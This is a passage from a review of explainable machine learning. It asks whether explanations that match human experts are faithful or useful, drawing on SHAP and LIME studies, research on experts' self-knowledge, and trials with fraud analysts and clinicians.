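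Jacovi and Goldberg, like Rudin, expect any explanation of a complicated model to be wrong for some inputs. They suggest measuring faithfulness in degrees, separately for each model, task and kind of input. If SHAP proved reliable for most patients but not for those with rare combinations of symptoms, the hospital could give a match less weight in those rare cases.

An explanation's faithfulness score depends on the measure used, since common measures can conflict. Some measures also give strange results. Wang and Wang found that hiding random pixels initially lowered an image network's score faster than hiding the pixels that Grad-CAM had marked as important. This is probably because scattered hidden pixels make a photograph unlike anything in the training data.

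Even a faithful match on a list of features leaves open how the model uses them, as the pneumonia model's asthma rule showed.

In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) compared eight language models by their agreement with people. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators had written examples to fool a model, then explained why the right answer was correct and why they thought the model had failed.

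In the simplest version of their test, Prasad and colleagues counted a word as important to the annotator if it also appeared in the annotator's written explanation, leaving out very common words such as "the". They compared these words with the scores from integrated gradients, an explainer for neural networks that they took to be faithful. To correct for chance agreement, they subtracted the agreement between the scores and an explanation written for a different example.

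Accuracy was a poor guide to how well a model matched people. The best match, a correlation of only 0.21, was for the smaller version of BERT, which got 48% of the answers right. The two most accurate models, at 58% and 55%, had correlations of 0.07 and 0.04. The least accurate, at 36%, had the lowest correlation, 0.01.

This comparison assumes that integrated gradients is equally faithful for all eight models. If it is less faithful for large models, the explainer may be partly causing their lower correlations. The researchers also scored each model only on examples it got wrong, so the scores are based on different sets of examples.

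### Familiar explanations and quick conclusions

In their 2025 review, Dembinsky and colleagues keep plausibility as a criterion because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. Ease of interpretation is the better reason, since acceptance is a doubtful benefit if the explanation is false.

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, agree that a match does not show that an explanation is correct, but they argue that explanations closer to human intuition are easier to understand. This gives an analyst a reason to prefer the more familiar of two equally faithful explanations. For example, a cardiologist would probably understand a single SHAP value for body size faster than separate values for weight and waist circumference, although both versions describe the model accurately.

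Zhou and colleagues note that people can also come to understand an unfamiliar explanation by changing their expectations, for instance by learning that punctuation affects a model's predictions. They did not test whether people find familiar explanations easier to understand.

Their experiments do show that readers may generalise too quickly from familiar explanations. When a language model classified a sentence as positive, SHAP gave "memorable" a score of 0.48 and "for" a score of −0.02. A reader might well conclude that the model gives a lot of weight to strongly positive words and almost none to filler words.

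Zhou and colleagues turned this conclusion into rules and checked them on other sentences. Words even more positive than "memorable" scored at least 0.48 only 3.1% of the time. For the rule to hold 90% of the time, it had to allow any score from −0.01 to 1, which rules out little more than such words counting against a positive verdict. Filler words scored between −0.05 and 0.05 only 64% of the time. The explanation may have been accurate for the first sentence, but it was a poor guide to the others.

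### Huskies, wolves and snow

A mismatch can be more useful than a match. In their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. LIME's explanation highlighted the snow instead of the animal. It would have scored very low if compared with an outline of the animal, but it revealed the classifier's main flaw, which was its reliance on snow.

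Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, call this a classic example of why nobody should deploy a black box, however accurate, without an explanation.

But snow is easy to see, and the researchers knew to look for it because they had planted the shortcut themselves. *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) also used planted shortcuts in image data, but tested whether explanations would reveal them to a user who did not know what the shortcut was. The explainers tested were ineffective, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions sometimes also pointed to a shortcut that the model did not use. A model may therefore still rely on a shortcut even if a reviewer finds nothing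 odd in its explanations.

In tabular data, a shortcut like postcode is easy to spot because it has its own column, but a shortcut can also be part of a sensible feature. In the additive model of intensive care deaths from the previous section, a lung-function value of 332 lowered the predicted risk because it mostly stood for a missing test. A doctor would expect lung function to be an important feature, so it would count as a match if we compared lists of features, but the sudden drop in risk at 332 is visible only on the feature's curve.

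Rizzo and colleagues describe an explanation as evidence from the model combined with a person's interpretation of it. In the lung example, a high importance score for lung function would be correct evidence. The doctor would naturally interpret it to mean that the model detects failing lungs, but this would miss part of what the model does.

### Plausibility and the inside of a model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, compared the plausibility of explanations with a measurement taken inside the models. They used 2,762 sentences from American news outlets. Trained annotators had marked half of them as biased and highlighted the words responsible. The researchers trained four language models, BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes each, to recognise the biased sentences. They then trained a second version of each, adding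 a reward for attention to the highlighted words, for eight models in all.

They measured plausibility by AUC, which here is the probability that an explainer scores a highlighted word higher than an unhighlighted one. The table below shows the best result from three explainers.

The internal measurement, retention, uses attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The researchers masked the highlighted words, then restored the original activity of the 30 most influential heads. Retention is the share of the model's original separation between biased and unbiased sentences that these heads reproduced.

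| Model | Training | Plausibility (AUC) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, small | Ordinary | 0.687 | 0.29 |
| RoBERTa, small | With highlights | 0.674 | 0.49 |
| RoBERTa, large | With highlights | 0.661 | 0.03 |
| BERT, large | Ordinary | 0.621 | 0.92 |
| RoBERTa, large | Ordinary | 0.620 | 0.07 |
| BERT, small | Ordinary | 0.583 | 0.57 |
| BERT, small | With highlights | 0.566 | 0.57 |
| BERT, large | With highlights | 0.535 | 0.41 |

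Chen and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the two. Spearman's correlation for these figures is about −0.31, but eight models are too few to distinguish that from zero, and the researchers acknowledge the small number. The highest retention was 0.92, but the full model's average probabilities for biased and unbiased sentences differed by only 0.016, so the 30 heads reproduced most of a very small difference.

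Retention is also a doubtful measure of how faithful these explanations are. It shows whether a few heads carry the prediction, whereas the explainers identify which words matter. If a model relied on exactly the highlighted words but spread the computation over many heads, its explanation would be plausible and faithful, but its retention would be low. The study is a good reason to measure plausibility and faithfulness separately, but it does not show that the plausible explanations were false. A more direct test would be to mask the words an explainer picked and measure how much the prediction changed.

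The training with highlights did not reliably make the explanations more plausible either. The best AUC rose for the large RoBERTa model and fell for the other three.

### Training on approved explanations

Developers can retrain a model until its explanation matches an expert's. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tests whether such training also stops the model from using a shortcut.

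The researchers pasted pictures of ten kinds of clothing onto photographs and trained image networks to identify the clothing. They also added a shortcut, which could be a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the right answer 95% of the time during training. In the main test it matched only by chance, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

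The outline of the clothing served as the human-approved explanation. Training minimised the sum

prediction error + *λ* × guidance error

where *λ* sets how much the guidance counts. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel compared two main types of guidance. One constrains the explanation, so the guidance error rises when the explainer gives credit to pixels outside the clothing. The other changes the training data, by making the network also classify copies of the images in which only the clothing is visible.

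Constraining the explanation increased the share of credit inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on the main test by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training data raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility. The researchers also tested the networks on images that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut. Training on clothing alone shifted the networks most clearly towards using the clothing, mainly when the shortcut was the corner square or a strongly linked background. It worked less well for the tint, which also covered the clothing and so remained in the copies.

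The constrained networks were trained using a gradient-based explainer, and their explanations improved most under similar explainers. The gains were weaker and less consistent under SHAP and LIME. If the networks had fully switched to using the clothing, we would expect all the explainers to show it, so the training probably changed how the explanations looked more than how the networks behaved. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Developers can also deliberately make explanations look acceptable while changing little about what the model does.

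Explanations also did not always become more faithful when the model improved. When the background matched the clothing 95% of the time, training on clothing alone made the model more accurate and more reliant on the clothing. But all six explainers became less faithful on a test that removes pixels in order of the importance the explainer assigns them.

These are simple artificial images, and Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel still think guided training, which constrains a model's explanations, can help when the approved explanation reflects the real causes. For example, a study of cracks based the approved explanation on the physical stress around the crack's tip.

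With tabular data, a developer could similarly penalise a heart-disease model for high SHAP values on postcode, or delete the postcode column and retrain. The cardiologist might then accept the model's explanation even though the model still relies on where the patient lives, through a correlated feature such as the name of the patient's clinic. The developer can check for this by testing the model on patients from districts where the link between address and heart disease is different.

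## Is an expert's account of their reasoning the right standard?

An expert's stated reasons may not accurately describe how the expert decides, and even if they do, the model's way of deciding may be better. Developers who train a model on approved explanations and analysts who score an explainer against an expert's list both assume that the approved or listed reasons are the right ones.

### How well people know their own reasons

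Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

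Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a judgement by applying a general theory about what usually causes such judgements. In an experiment by Nisbett and a colleague, participants read a woman's application to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. Five details varied between versions of the file, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and reported how much each detail had influenced each rating. A second group did not see the file and guessed how such details would affect a rating.

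The participants' reports correlated .94 with the true effects of the details for ratings of intelligence, but −.31 for liking, .14 for sympathy and .11 for flexibility. The outsiders' guesses were about as accurate on every rating, so the participants seemed to have no inside knowledge.

However, each correlation covers only five details, too few to rule out fairly accurate reports. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the participants did have some access to their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong.

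They expect experts to describe their reasoning more accurately where training has supplied explicit rules, as when a mechanic decides whether a car has an ignition fault. But an expert may just be repeating the rules she learned. To check this, they suggest asking a stockbroker how a colleague weighs the evidence. If her description of the colleague predicts her own decisions as well as her description of herself does, that self-description contains nothing beyond what the profession shares.

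A model that uses the features a cardiologist lists may therefore match only what her textbook says. That is enough for an analyst checking whether the model uses medically accepted features, but it does not show that the model reasons as she does.

### What experts say and what they do

Psychologists can compare an expert's account of her reasoning with her decisions. They fit a linear model that predicts her decisions on a set of cases from the features of those cases, then compare the model's weights with the ones she states.

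Suppose a cardiologist divides 100 points among three features according to how much each affects her judgement. She gives 40 to high blood pressure, 30 to smoking and 30 to diabetes. She then rates the urgency of eight imaginary patients, one for each combination of features:

| | Neither smoking nor diabetes | Smoking only | Diabetes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
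| High blood pressure | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |

Because every combination occurs once, each regression weight is the difference between two averages. Patients with high blood pressure average 55 and the others 15, so the weight is 40. Smokers average 40 and non-smokers 30, so the weight is 10. Diabetes has a weight of 0, since patients average 35 with or without it. Scaled to total 100 points, the weights in her decisions are 80 for blood pressure, 20 for smoking and 0 for diabetes.

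This regression is a post-hoc explanation of a person, and it has some of the same weaknesses as an explanation of a model. If the cardiologist had rated real patients, and most of those with diabetes also had high blood pressure, the regression could not have separated the two effects reliably. The result also depends on the measure used. An analyst who reported shares of variance would square the weights, giving blood pressure 94% and smoking 6%, which would make the cardiologist look even more one-sided.

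Something similar happened in an early study of experts. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks described by 11 factors. John and Edwards (1978) review ways to measure importance weights in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*. They report that the brokers' stated weights agreed closely with the sizes of the factors' effects on their ratings, but that weights based on shares of variance were more extreme. Slovic also found that both brokers let the effect of one factor depend on another, which no list of weights can express.

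Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and concluded that people had poor insight into how they weighted information in their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson call this conclusion fair, but they were more struck that almost all the studies had found at least some correspondence between the weights people reported and those inferred from their judgments. John and Edwards argue that the 1971 conclusion was no longer justifiable, if it ever had been.

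The studies they collected suggest that stated weights are informative but incomplete. In one from 1975, by Cook and Stewart, people judged applicants for financial aid on three features and applicants for graduate school on seven. The squared correlations between their decisions and three kinds of prediction were:

| Task | Equal weights | Stated weights | Weights fitted to the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
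| Financial aid (3 features) | .62 | .74 | .80 |
| Graduate admissions (7 features) | .39 | .53 | .66 |

The stated weights predicted the decisions better than equal weights did, so people knew something about their own priorities. But the stated weights predicted less well than the fitted weights, even after a correction for overfitting, and this gap was larger with seven features than with three.

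People may also believe they use more features than they do. In a 1970 study by Summers and colleagues, participants predicted the growth of developing countries from four features. Far fewer features had statistically significant weights than the participants said they had used. But a small effect can miss significance when there are too few cases, so some of the features without significant weights may still have slightly affected the predictions.

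Experience doesn't necessarily make people's accounts of their reasoning more accurate. A 1972 study led by Slovic compared the average weights people said they gave to different factors with the average weights derived from their decisions about stocks. The correlation was .79 for students but only .34 for stockbrokers. Slovic suggested that the students had recently learned how to evaluate stocks, while the brokers did it more or less automatically. If the same is true of doctors, the most experienced ones may give the least accurate lists.

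These two correlations are weak evidence for that conclusion because they cover only eight features. John and Edwards also point out that correlation is a poor way to compare weights. Weights of .9999 and .0001 correlate perfectly with weights of .5001 and .4999, although one feature has almost no influence in the first pair and both have nearly equal influence in the second.

### Sparse trees and actual decisions

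Suppose the cardiologist in the example refers every patient she rates at 50 or above. A decision tree that tests only for high blood pressure reproduces all eight of her decisions, four referrals and four non-referrals. But its feature agreement with her stated list is only 1/3, whereas an explanation that names all three features scores 3/3.

This could also be true of the pancreatic cancer tree, despite its low similarity to the oncologists' ratings. The tree learned from doctors' actual treatment decisions, but it predicted only 66% of them correctly at best, so it is weak evidence about how doctors decide. A better test would ask the same oncologists to rate the features and then make treatment decisions for a set of cases, and compare each model with both the ratings and the decisions.

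A decision tree that reproduced every one of a cardiologist's decisions might still not follow the cardiologist's thinking. The cardiologist may consider diabetes each time and conclude that it makes no difference for that patient, so a tree could match the decisions without including diabetes at all.

### When simple models predict better than experts

Matching an expert's decisions is a sensible goal only if the decisions are good. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, describes two types of linear model that had predicted outcomes better than human judges in tasks where both the features and the outcome could be coded. One type learns its weights from past outcomes, and the other learns them from the judge's own decisions. The usual explanation for why the second type outperforms the judge it imitates is that people are inconsistent, while the model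 applies the same weights to every case.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that the weights in a linear model often hardly matter. For example, the ratings of a graduate admissions committee at the University of Oregon had a correlation of .19 with professors' later ratings of the students. A model that gave equal weight to test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the student's previous college had a correlation of .48. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee because it could include only admitted students, who would all have had fairly high committee ratings, and that narrow range lowers the correlation.

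Equal weights can do so well because they can produce nearly the same scores as the true weights. In an example from John and Edwards, four uncorrelated features with true weights of .40, .22, .20 and .18 give scores that correlate at .944 with equally weighted scores. The agreement is worse when features are negatively correlated, for instance when the cheapest flats are usually the furthest from work.

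Dawes's equal-weight models still depended on people to choose the features and to know whether each one raises or lowers the outcome. If very different weights predict almost equally well, there is no strong reason to expect a model to match an expert's ranking of the features by importance. Her choice of features and her view of their direction are therefore more useful standards than her ranking, which is a reason to prefer feature agreement and direction checks to rank correlation.

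### The albumin/globulin ratio

Experts can also fail to list a feature that matters. In *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021) trained boosted trees on 1,534 patients with mild strokes at a hospital in Kumamoto, Japan, to predict which patients would have a significant disability when they left hospital. Of these patients, 262 did. Clinicians expected most of the leading features under SHAP, such as the severity of the stroke on admission. The albumin/globulin ratio, which compares two kinds of protein in the blood, was unexpected. It is ranked sixth in one passage of the paper and eighth in another.

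A ratio above 1.5 multiplied the predicted odds of a bad outcome by about 0.74. For a patient who otherwise had the average risk of 17%, this would lower the risk to about 13%.

Nohara and colleagues do not know the mechanism. Albumin may protect the brain after a stroke, but they doubt that it is the only cause, because albumin was also a separate feature and had little importance. Its low importance is only weak evidence against it, because splitting on albumin adds less once trees split on the ratio. They also found that patients with a high ratio mostly had low levels of D-dimer. High levels are a sign of recent blood clots and predicted worse outcomes, so the ratio may partly be a proxy for clotting.

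The pattern could also be due to chance. The model had 1,714 features, more than the number of patients, so one or two surprising features near the top would not be unusual. Nohara and colleagues call for further analysis but did not test the pattern at a second hospital, so their study does not confirm that the ratio is a cause or trace the pattern to a flaw in the data.

Other surprises have been misleading. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data came from intensive care, and the drop in risk at a lung-function value of 332 came from missing tests. A match score should count these patterns against the model, but it would also count the albumin/globulin ratio against it, even though that ratio might be a discovery. Researchers can tell whether a surprising feature is misleading or a discovery only by investigating it.

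Its exact rank matters less, because ranks depend on how features are grouped, as in the example of weight and waist circumference. The same model had ten separate scores for patients' ability to manage daily activities. When Nohara and colleagues combined these scores' SHAP values, daily activities became the second most important feature.

### When experts disagree

So far the standard has been one expert's list, or a list that a panel agreed on, as in the pancreatic cancer study. An agreed list hides any disagreement among the experts.

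Scoring each feature by the share of experts who name it keeps their disagreement visible. Prasad and colleagues did this for 60 of their language examples. Three of the researchers marked the words they thought the original annotator had considered important, and a word marked by two of them scored 2/3.

The same method works for a table. Suppose five cardiologists each name three features. Three of them choose blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. The fourth replaces smoking with diabetes, and the fifth chooses blood pressure, diabetes and age. An analyst could compare each explanation with all five lists:

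| Features in the explanation | Average feature agreement | Agreement with the closest cardiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Blood pressure, diabetes, age | 0.53 | 1.00 |

No list of three features can average more than 0.80 here, and the cardiologists' average agreement with one another is only 0.67. Reporting both figures lets readers see that 0.80 is the highest possible average. If the panel had instead settled on the majority's list, the first explanation would have scored 1.00 and the second 0.33.

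*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues against treating any single explanation as the definitive standard. It discusses language models that explain their own answers, particularly in ambiguous or subjective tasks such as identifying hate speech. In these tasks, annotators give different but valid reasons because their backgrounds and values differ. The paper recommends that evaluations accept several valid explanations and that domain experts validate them. It also recommends that researchers record who is judging, since technical terms may convince a lay reader of an explanation that a doctor would recognise as wrong.

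The argument applies less directly to medical predictions. Two cardiologists may describe the same risk differently and both be right, but if they disagree about whether a feature raises the risk, at least one is wrong about those patients. Accepting more reference explanations also makes the test easier to pass. In the table, both explanations match at least one cardiologist's list perfectly, although four of the five cardiologists left age off their lists. Analysts who accept several reference explanations should therefore report the average match, the best match, and how well a random list would match.

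### What human reasons leave out

Even reasons that every expert accepts may be incomplete. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) took passages that people had marked as the reasons for a label and tested their sufficiency and comprehensiveness on models. The human reasons did not necessarily score well. A good reason can still score poorly because a model may need words that people take for granted, or may behave oddly on a fragment of text if it was trained on whole documents.

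When people explain judgements about tabular data, they are especially likely to leave out features that are absent. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that many judgements depend on something not happening, but that people rarely mention it. In the fever-and-cough example from the first section, a doctor might explain one patient's low risk by saying "it's only a fever", whereas SHAP gives the missing cough a score of −30.

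A comparison based on the doctor's words would count the cough as a mismatch, even though "only" implies that she considered it. To avoid this, an analyst can show experts the value of every feature and ask which normal or absent findings affected their judgement.

### Causes and correlations

The best reason to keep expert knowledge as a standard is that experts may know why a feature matters. A correlation can disappear when a model moves to another hospital, but a feature that causes the outcome is more likely to keep predicting it there.

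In the Queensland hospital data, for instance, the number of recorded vital signs helped predict which patients would deteriorate. Suppose 10 of 100 patients on a ward deteriorate, and nurses check 8 of those 10 often because they look ill. The nurses also check 9 of the other 90 often. Of the 17 patients checked often, 8 deteriorate, so a model that uses only this feature learns a risk of 47% for such patients. If a second hospital has monitors that check everyone often, the model will give every patient there a risk of 47%, although only 10% deteriorate. Low oxygen saturation should remain a warning sign at both hospitals, because a lack of oxygen harms patients however often nurses check them.

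A test on patients from the first hospital would not reveal this problem, but a clinician who knew why nurses check some patients more often could predict it. Her objection to the feature would be valuable even if a linear model predicted outcomes better than she did.

Experts' beliefs about causes can be wrong too. Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments in which people whose theories predicted a correlation saw one that did not exist, and people with no such theory missed strong correlations. An analyst should ask what evidence supports each feature on the expert's list. A feature backed by a clinical trial or a well-understood mechanism is a stronger standard than one based on experience alone. When an expert and a model still disagree about a feature, the analyst can test the model with and without it at a hospital where staff treat and monitor patients differently.

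## Do explanations that look human help people decide?

Explanations are meant for people, so researchers can also test whether people do better with an explanation than without one. "Better" can mean three things. A cardiologist may find the explanation clear and convincing, she may be able to use it to predict the model's output for the next patient, or she may make better decisions about her patients.

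An explanation can seem sensible and help people predict the model, yet fail to help them make a good decision. Suppose a model underestimates the risk of heart attack in young women, and SHAP correctly reports that a patient's age lowered her score. The cardiologist finds this sensible, and she can predict that the next young woman will also get a low score. She then sends home a patient she would otherwise have examined. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which neither people's opinions of explanations nor their success at predicting the model showed how well they would do the real task.

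To show that explanations improve decisions, a study also has to test the model's predictions without them. In a 2018 trial by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists anticipated low blood oxygen during surgery better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. But nobody saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions may have produced the whole improvement.

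### The first fraud trial

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) included the missing comparison. Three professional fraud analysts accepted or declined payments to an online retailer whose fraud model, a variant of a random forest, was already in use. They saw only payments that the model was uncertain about.

In the first stage of the trial, the analysts saw only the payment details. In the second, they also saw the model's risk score, and in the third, they also saw the six features that contributed most to the score. These features came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which implements the Saabas method described earlier. The researchers selected the payments so that half were fraudulent.

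| What analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

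The score made the analysts faster (p < .01) but less accurate (p = .08). A p-value of .08 means that a gap at least this large would arise about 8% of the time if the score made no difference, and the trial's threshold for significance was 10%. Explanations seemed to recover part of the lost accuracy, but no explainer differed significantly from the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that explanations significantly improved accuracy in this trial, but Jesus and colleagues do not report a significant improvement.

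### The redesigned trial

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several members of the first team, gave the same three analysts payments they had not seen before. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work. The analysts could also escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they do in practice but could not in the first trial.

The new trial had seven arms with 500 payments each. Five repeated the conditions of the first trial, and two used fake explanations. One of these listed random features from the model's data. The other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the card number.

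Accuracy was no longer the main measure, because it counts a declined customer and an accepted fraud as equally bad, whatever the sum involved. The researchers instead calculated the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue possible, which they call percent dollar regret. With their estimates filled in, it is

$$\text{regret} = \frac{3 \times \text{fraud accepted} + 0.8 \times \text{legitimate payments declined}}{4 \times \text{all legitimate payments}}$$

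where each quantity is a total in dollars. A legitimate customer is worth the present purchase plus three times as much in future business, which gives the 4. Declining her payment has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment. Accepting a fraud costs three times its value, partly because card companies penalise shops with a lot of fraud.

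Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Without the score, she declines 16 legitimate payments and accepts eight frauds, so she is right 76% of the time. She loses $80 on each legitimate payment she declines and $300 on each fraud she accepts, which comes to 16 × $80 + 8 × $300 = $3,680 of a possible $34,000, a regret of 10.8%. With the score, she declines only ten legitimate payments but still accepts eight frauds. Her accuracy rises to 82%, but her regret falls only to 9.4% because most of the loss comes from the frauds she accepts.

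The trial produced a similar pattern:

| What analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
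| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

The score made the analysts faster (p = .0001) and more accurate (p = .03), but did not significantly reduce regret. Adding an explanation did not significantly change regret or accuracy, but it slowed the analysts down, significantly with the tree version of SHAP (p = .01) and TreeInterpreter (p = .03).

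The decision times include ten minutes that the researchers added for every escalated payment to represent the senior analyst's work. The analysts escalated 16 payments with SHAP and 11 with the score alone, and those five extra escalations account for 6 of the 16 seconds that SHAP added to the average decision. Fewer escalations also account for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved.

This also affects the comparison with random features, where analysts took 11 seconds less than with SHAP. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the random ones, which came last. But the analysts also escalated ten fewer payments with random features, which is enough to explain the whole difference in time.

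### Why the two trials differ

Part of the answer is that the explainers' advantage over the score alone was not significant in the first trial, so the second trial had little to contradict. The score-only arm of the first trial had just 200 payments, and unusually poor results there by chance would have made every explainer look helpful.

The ranking also depends on the share of fraud in the sample. If the analysts in the first trial had made the same kinds of error on a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 80% with LIME or SHAP, 78% with TreeInterpreter, 77% with the details alone and 72% with the score. The details alone would have dropped from first place to fourth. But the analysts might have behaved differently with less fraud, because people who expect fraud to be rare probably accept too many payments when half are fraudulent.

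The explainers would still have been ahead of the score after this change to the sample, so the share of fraud alone cannot explain why their lead disappeared. The second trial also changed the measure, the available decisions and the number of payments, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed.

The choice of measure affects which explainer looks best. In the second trial, LIME had the highest accuracy of all seven arms but also the highest regret, or estimated loss. With LIME, the analysts declined fewer legitimate payments than with the score alone, but they also caught less fraud. The differences in regret between the arms were not significant, and Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant difference under any of the other cost estimates they tried.

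The second trial is better evidence about this retailer, but it doesn't prove that explanations have no effect. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score and around 39% with explanations, but each arm contained only about 75 frauds, so the drop could be chance or a real harm. All the analysts saw the arms in stages, which mixes the effect of explanations with that of practice. They also got no feedback on their decisions and reviewed only the cases where the model was least certain. Neither trial included a transparent model.

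### Ratings of plausible explanations

The arm with irrelevant details comes closest to testing whether an explanation has to look sensible to be useful. The analysts noticed the difference, as they were less confident in their decisions than with the real explainers. They also rated the quality of the available information lower than when they had no explanation, even though they had the same payment details and score in both cases. Yet their regret and accuracy were about the same as with SHAP.

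The real explanations raised confidence instead. Analysts were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant, but the analysts did not decide any better or escalate significantly fewer payments. An explanation that only raises confidence could do harm if it stops an analyst from checking a doubtful payment.

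Ratings may also be a poor guide to which explainer people prefer. In the first trial, analysts rated LIME significantly worse than the other two explainers for helping them decide faster. Jesus and colleagues thought this might be because LIME kept naming the same features; one appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. In the second trial, the same three analysts gave their highest ratings for confidence and information quality when they had LIME. The questions were different, and the analysts saw SHAP before the other explainers, so the order may have affected their answers.

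Plausibility could still affect decisions by determining whether people read an explanation. In interviews after the second trial, one analyst said that how carefully they considered explanations depended on whether the explanations consistently matched their experience. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result. Such habits save time when the explainer is poor. But if a faithful explainer shows that the model relies on a shortcut, an analyst may dismiss the explanation as implausible and miss the problem with the model.

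Doctors' opinions of explanations have the same limits as the analysts' ratings. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, asked ten clinicians to look at three patients' cases with explanations from a heart-disease model. They rated usefulness from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| SHAP plot for the whole model | 4.5 |
| Statement of what would lower the risk | 4.2 |
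| LIME for one patient | 3.1 |

The clinicians praised the SHAP plot for showing at once which features mattered most, and found LIME too technical. This is evidence that they liked the plot, but the study did not measure their decisions or test whether they could predict the model's output. The SHAP plot described the whole model, so their praise also doesn't show that they preferred SHAP to LIME for explaining a single patient's prediction. They saw SHAP explanations for single patients too, but Hossain and colleagues report no rating for these.

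The statements about lowering risk show how a popular explanation can mislead. One example was that reducing a patient's cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would cut the risk by 15%. A clinician liked being able to tell patients what to change. But the statement describes only how the model's output would change. A doctor who repeated it as medical advice would make the same mistake as the business researchers who treated SHAP values as facts about the world.

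### Predicting the model

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues ran two online studies of 168 people each to test whether transparent models are easier to understand. Participants in the first worked in education and saw models that predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year. Those in the second worked in property and saw models that predicted whether a house near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000.

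Each participant saw one transparent model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest with or without SHAP. They predicted each model's output for one student or house, named the feature that most influenced the model's predictions overall, and rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

| Transparent against black-box models | Education | Housing |
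|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | No significant difference (p = .296) | No significant difference (p = .296) |
| Naming the top feature | No significant difference (p = .087) | No significant difference (p = .108) |
| Feeling of understanding | No significant difference (p = .094) | Lower for transparent models (p = .014) |
| Confusion | Higher for transparent models (p = .004) | Higher for transparent models (p < .001) |

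Bell and colleagues write in their discussion that the two kinds of model did not differ on any of the four measures, but in their own results, participants found the transparent models more confusing.

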